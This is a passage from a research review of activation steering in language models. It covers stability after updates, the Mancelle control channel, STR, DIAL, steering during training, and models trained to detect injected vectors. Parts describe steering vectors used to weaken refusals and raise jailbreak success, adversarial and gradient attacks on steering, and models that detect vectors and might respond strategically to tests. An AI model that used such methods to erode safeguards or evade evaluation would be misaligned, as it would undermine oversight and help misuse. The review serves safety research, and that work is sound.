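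Comparing two models on the same concepts and prompts reduces the error in the measured difference between them, because a concept that is hard in both models lowers both scores and mostly cancels out. Trials that use the same vector share its flaws, so Kocielnik and colleagues grouped their trials by vector when they computed standard errors. Nguyen and colleagues always took the most probable token, which makes a run repeatable, but a vector built from different examples could still give a different result.

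### After a model update

The least tested requirement is that the score should still hold after a small update. A developer might fine-tune a model on a few thousand new conversations and release it under the same name, but nobody seems to have run a full steering audit before and after such a change.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* provides some indirect evidence. It transferred vectors trained to improve mathematics between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of the same Qwen models, and between two versions of a Llama model. In most cases the transferred vector kept a worthwhile part of the gain from the model's own vector. The differences between these versions are much larger than those from a routine update, so an old vector will probably often still work after such an update. But the share of the gain kept is a ratio, like the earlier figures for vectors mapped between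 models, so it doesn't show whether the new model is harder to steer.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined steering built into the weights. The steering survived further fine-tuning better in some models than in others, and safety-related steering was more vulnerable than style steering, although this may be specific to the behaviours tested. The paper recommends retesting each model after fine-tuning. Adding a vector while the model runs avoids part of the problem, because the developer can compute a new vector after each update, but the audit then has to cover the new vector too.

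An auditor could test stability directly with fairly little compute by running the whole procedure twice on the unchanged model, with new examples and seeds, and then once on the updated model. If the two runs on the unchanged model differ by 4 points, a drop of 5 points after the update is no reason to think the update changed the model's steerability. The auditor should also try the old vector at its old settings on the updated model, since a developer who doesn't know about the update will keep using them.

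## Whether steerability can be built in or trained out

A routine update might change a model's steerability by accident, but a developer could also change it on purpose, either to make the model respond reliably to some form of control or to stop added vectors from working on it. Researchers have had more success with the first aim, though mostly with controls other than steering vectors.

### A control channel trained from the start

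Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trained two models, Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M, to take a description of the coming text through a separate input. Their argument starts from the fact that an ordinary model has to infer from the text so far what kind of text comes next. Suppose the training text mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. The probability of the next token x after the context c is:

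p(x | c) = Σ_f p(x | c, f) · p(f | c)

Here f is the source of the text. A few Reddit-like sentences in the context raise the probability that the source is Reddit, so whoever writes the context also controls the style. A model that receives f as a separate input only has to model p(x | c, f), so the context can no longer change the source.

Castillo and colleagues replaced the single label f with a large set of labels:

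1. Cut documents into segments of 128 tokens. At 15% of the boundaries, shuffle the continuations, so that the earlier text is a poor guide to what follows.
2. Run each segment on its own through Gemma 3 4B and record which sparse autoencoder features become active. After filtering and grouping, the 3B model had 844 labels, each with a short description.
3. For each segment, choose about a dozen labels that apply and about a dozen that do not. The exact numbers vary at random.
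4. Feed the labels to an encoder, a second network with as many layers as the main one. The main network reads the encoder's output, but nothing flows back, so the text cannot change it.
5. Train the model to predict each token from the earlier text and the labels. Also train it to predict the next segment's labels, so that it can write when nobody supplies them.

The model learns to rely on the labels because they come from the text it has to predict. If Y is the segment, C the earlier text and F the labels, the lowest possible loss falls from H(Y | C) to H(Y | C, F), where H measures the remaining uncertainty. For example, if the earlier text leaves two topics equally likely and the labels reveal which one follows, reading them lowers that loss by one bit. Shuffling makes the labels more useful, and it raised the 400M model's steering score at full strength by 12%.

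Castillo and colleagues steer the finished model by taking a difference of means over labels instead of activations, then replacing some or all of the model's predicted labels with the result. When steered at full strength with labels for loans and mortgages, the 3B model explained the price of Kobe beef in terms of liquidity premiums and credit risk, but at low strength it wrote about marbling and farming practices.

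### Results at two sizes

Castillo and colleagues tested 100 new concepts with ten instructions each. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 2 on AxBench's three scales. Where a method has an adjustable strength, the table uses the one with the highest concept score:

| Model | Control | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Separate channel | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
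| Pythia 2.8B | Difference of means | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia 2.8B, trained on steered replies | Prompt | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Difference of means | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| Mancelle-400M | Separate channel | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| Matched 399M model | Difference of means | 1.43 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
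| Matched 399M model | Prompt | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.89 |

The table understates how well the difference of means can work, because that method's concept score peaks after the text has broken down. At lower strengths, where the harmonic mean of relevance and fluency was still about 1, its concept score was 0.50 in Pythia, 0.61 in SmolLM3 3B and 0.94 in Qwen. Unsteered replies scored a little under 0.3, so the gain in Qwen was about three times the gain in Pythia. The separate channel still did better than all three. Its fluency score of 0.97 probably understates how fluent its replies were, because people gave an average of 1.50 to replies that the judge rated 1.

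A version of Pythia with ordinary pretraining got the highest concept score. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned it on 361,000 replies written around various concepts, with the concept stated in the prompt. They note that the comparison favours this model because its training and test prompts contained the same kind of instruction. Even so, strong steering doesn't require a special form of pretraining, and robustness is the better argument for the channel.

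The robustness test added text to the user's request, intended to remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent. When another language model wrote this text, the channel kept 92% of its concept score, compared with 85% for the fine-tuned Pythia and 26% for ordinary prompting in Qwen. Pythia's remaining score was still higher than the channel's (1.41 vs. 1.23). But when an attack with access to the model's gradients optimised the input directly, the channel kept 81% of its score and Pythia only 33%.

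The 400M comparison is better controlled, because the matched model has the same training data and almost the same number of parameters. After the attacks, the channel's concept score was between 1.25 and 1.50, while no method on the matched model scored above 0.83. But the matched model looked about as robust when scores were measured as a share of their starting values, because it had little steering to lose. The 400M study also didn't include the strongest alternative from the 3B tests, a model trained to take the concept from its prompt.

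The channel may also reduce general ability. On a set of benchmarks where random guessing would score about 0, Mancelle-3B scored 0.32 and the ordinary fine-tuned Pythia scored 0.34. Castillo and colleagues attribute this gap to repeating the training text nearly ten times. At 400M, Mancelle scored 0.15 and the matched model scored 0.22. Repetition does not easily explain this larger gap, since both models trained on the same documents for the same number of steps. A second control with the same main network as Mancelle scored 0.21. Mancelle may score lower because in normal use it has to predict its own labels, which add no information to the earlier text and may be wrong.

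### Added vectors still work on the new model

These scores do not measure how well a steering vector would work on Mancelle, because Mancelle is controlled through a trained input. Castillo and colleagues used vectors only to undo the steering. They subtracted each concept's difference-of-means direction about three quarters of the way through each model. The doses were the same relative to each model's typical activation length, which ranged from 13 in SmolLM3 to about 7,400 in Mancelle.

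They then looked for the largest loss of the concept that left fluency at 80% or more of its original level:

| How the concept entered the reply | Share removed by subtraction |
|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B's channel | 39% |
| Difference of means, three open models | 51–65% |
| Fine-tuning for that concept, three open models | 35–43% |
| Ordinary prompt, three open models | 10–16% |

The first row is for labels built from examples, with a 95% interval of 17% to 46%. Subtracting a direction therefore weakens the channel about as much as it weakens ordinary steering, and apparently more than it weakens a prompt. A developer who hosts the model could use the channel to resist hostile text from users, but it would not stop someone who can edit the activations.

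### Methods that leave most of the model alone

*STR* (2026) is a more direct attempt to improve steering with added vectors. It trains a replacement for the per-token network at the steering layer. The training aims to let steering still reach its target, keep it from disturbing other behaviour, and leave the unsteered model working as before. The researcher then freezes the replacement and builds vectors on it in the usual way.

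The test used vectors for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction. These vectors can also make a model comply with harmful requests. For vectors trained only to reach their target, the success rate of harmful requests on three safety datasets not used in training fell from 42% to 14% in Gemma 3 4B and from 35% to 13% in Gemma 3 12B. This is good evidence that changing one layer can make a vector more precise, which may matter more in practice than making it stronger.

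*DIAL* (2026) aims at instructions instead. It trains a small adapter that edits a frozen model's activations and so sets how closely the model follows an instruction such as "Keep it short". The training target combines the model's next-token probabilities with and without the instruction:

π_α ∝ π_base^(1−α) · π_prompted^α

α sets the level of adherence to the instruction, not the strength of a fixed vector. If a word has a probability of 20% without the instruction and 50% with it, and there is only one alternative, its target probability is 33% at α = 0.5 and 80% at α = 2. At each token, the adapter computes a direction and a threshold, and it pushes the activation along that direction only if the activation falls short of the threshold. Concept scores rose steadily with α, whereas ordinary steering often overshoots.

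Adapters for different model families learned different sizes of edit and different balances between lengthening the activation and rotating it. This fits the view that models need different settings, and training can find those settings automatically. HyperSteer, an earlier method that *DIAL* reviews, instead trains a network to turn a description of a concept into a steering vector to add to the activation. Neither method changes the original weights, so both improve control of a model without changing how it responds to an ordinary vector.

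### Training with the vector switched on

Developers can also steer a model during training. In preventative steering, as *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes it, the developer adds a fixed vector for an unwanted trait throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning puts less pressure on the weights to encode it.

Such training can make the vector less effective later. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied preference training on Dolci, a public dataset that taught several models to refuse fewer harmful requests. To strengthen refusal, they steered against it while the model trained on the preferred answers, so that the model would have to learn to refuse more to compensate. When they added the refusal vector at a range of strengths after training, it had less effect than before. A vector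 recomputed from the trained model also worked less well than expected, though the shortfall was smaller.

A simplified equation shows how this could happen:

refusal logit = b + sα

Here b is the model's own tendency to refuse, and s is its sensitivity to the vector. If s is 1 and training uses α = −2, the vector lowers the logit by 2. Training can cancel this by raising b by 2, as intended, or by reducing s to 0. Both changes give the same logit during training because α never varies, but after the second, the vector no longer affects the logit.

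Recomputing the vector recovered some of the effect, so the refusal direction had partly moved. The remaining loss suggests that the model also responded less to the new direction, although a model that already refuses more has less room to respond.

Bhalla and colleagues then steered towards refusal on the rejected answers, some of which refused harmful requests. The vector accounted for the refusals there, so there was less need for training to suppress them. This worked better and preserved more of the vector's later effect. Steering during training therefore doesn't have to make a model harder to steer, and the risk seems greatest when the model has to counteract the vector to fit the data. The evidence covers only refusal, so it is unclear whether vectors for other behaviours would also become less effective.

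*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for mathematics. Adding a steering vector while Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on school mathematics raised its later accuracy from 59% to as much as 64%. Accuracy was lower if the vector was still added after training, even though this matched the training conditions. Training had moved the activations almost at right angles to the vector (cosine −0.05), as if the vector had already supplied the change needed in its own direction.

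This result is weaker evidence that the model lost steerability, because the same vector did not improve the original model's accuracy either. It shows that a vector can be useful during training but not afterwards.

### Detecting a vector without resisting it

A model might resist steering better if it could detect it. Fonseca Rivera trained seven models to report added vectors, using 500 concepts and questions such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?" Some training examples had no vector, some had random noise, and some had a prompt that named the wrong concept.

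On 121 new concepts, the trained models detected between 43% and 95.5% of the vectors, up from 0–8% before training. None reported a vector when none was present. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, named the right concept 71% of the time. But detection depended on the vector's direction. In one test, the trained model detected about 90% of difference-of-means vectors but only 1% of vectors built from the main direction of variation.

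Fonseca Rivera then steered five of the seven models towards specific wrong answers to 150 factual questions. The table gives the average success rate over six strengths:

| Model | Vectors detected after training | Steering success before | Steering success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
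| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five models became easier to steer after training, by 4 to 25 percentage points, partly because they stayed coherent at higher steering strengths. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent and so could not count as the targeted wrong answer. The trained version still wrote fluently at that strength and often gave the targeted answer.

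A model can learn to detect steering without learning to resist it, because detection and resistance depend on different outputs. Suppose d is the direction that makes the model report a steering vector v, and a is the direction that favours the wrong answer over the right one. In a simple linear approximation, adding v with strength α raises the logit for reporting by α(d · v) and the wrong answer's logit relative to the right one's by α(a · v). Training for detection makes d · v large, but nothing in that training makes a · v small.

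Measurements inside Gemma are consistent with this. Vectors for different concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction in the later layers, and the model's report depended on that direction. Fonseca Rivera argues that this signal does not feed back to cancel the vector's effect on the answer.

The fine-tuning also damaged the models. Gemma, which had the largest rise in steering success, fell from 74% to 51% on MMLU. Without a steering vector, Qwen 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the fine-tuning and 23% afterwards. A model with weaker knowledge and weaker refusals would probably be easier to steer even if it had never learned to detect anything. Fine-tuning a control model for just as long on an unrelated task would show how much of the increase in steering success comes from learning to detect.

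Fonseca Rivera suggested training models to give correct answers while a steering vector is present, but did not test this. The refusal experiment by Bhalla and colleagues gives some reason to expect such training to work for the vectors it uses. Resistance to unfamiliar vectors would be harder to train if resistance depends on a vector's direction as much as detection does.

### Whether developers should want it

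When a model is easy to steer, researchers can test what a direction does, and developers can change a behaviour without retraining. Safety researchers also use steering vectors to make a model behave as if nobody were testing it. A model that detected the vector could respond strategically, which would make the test less informative.

Steerability also helps people misuse models with public weights, because they can add a vector that weakens the safeguards. Steering can also do harm unintentionally. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that contrastive activation addition changed how often jailbreak attempts succeeded, with larger effects in larger models. The method also made models refuse harmless requests more often. Removing the part of the vector that overlapped with the refusal direction only partly restored the original safety.

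Resistance to steering hinders people making helpful interventions as well as those making harmful ones. McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes recovers from steering without special training. They point out that a model cannot distinguish a harmful intervention from a helpful one.

A developer has little reason to train steerability out of a model that only it can access internally. Outsiders cannot add vectors to such a model, so the developer would lose a tool and gain little protection. The channel in Mancelle is more attractive because it defends against the text that outsiders can supply. It would have to require less computing power, though, since Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much as pretraining.

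If a model's weights are public, resistance to steering could make misuse harder, but anyone who can add a vector can also fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning that was not meant to weaken Qwen's refusals raised its compliance from 1% to 23%. Resistance to vectors would therefore be a weak safeguard on its own, and it would make the model harder for independent researchers to examine. A built-in channel would not prevent misuse either, because whoever has the weights can set the labels.

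A compromise would be a model that is easy to steer towards refusal and hard to steer away from it. Making the model less sensitive to the refusal direction cannot achieve this, because it weakens steering both ways. The model's response would have to be nonlinear in the steering strength. This may be possible, because in some tests steering strengthened Tülu 3 8B's refusals more reliably than it weakened them. To find out whether training can widen that gap, a developer would have to measure the effect of steering towards and away from refusal, before and after training.
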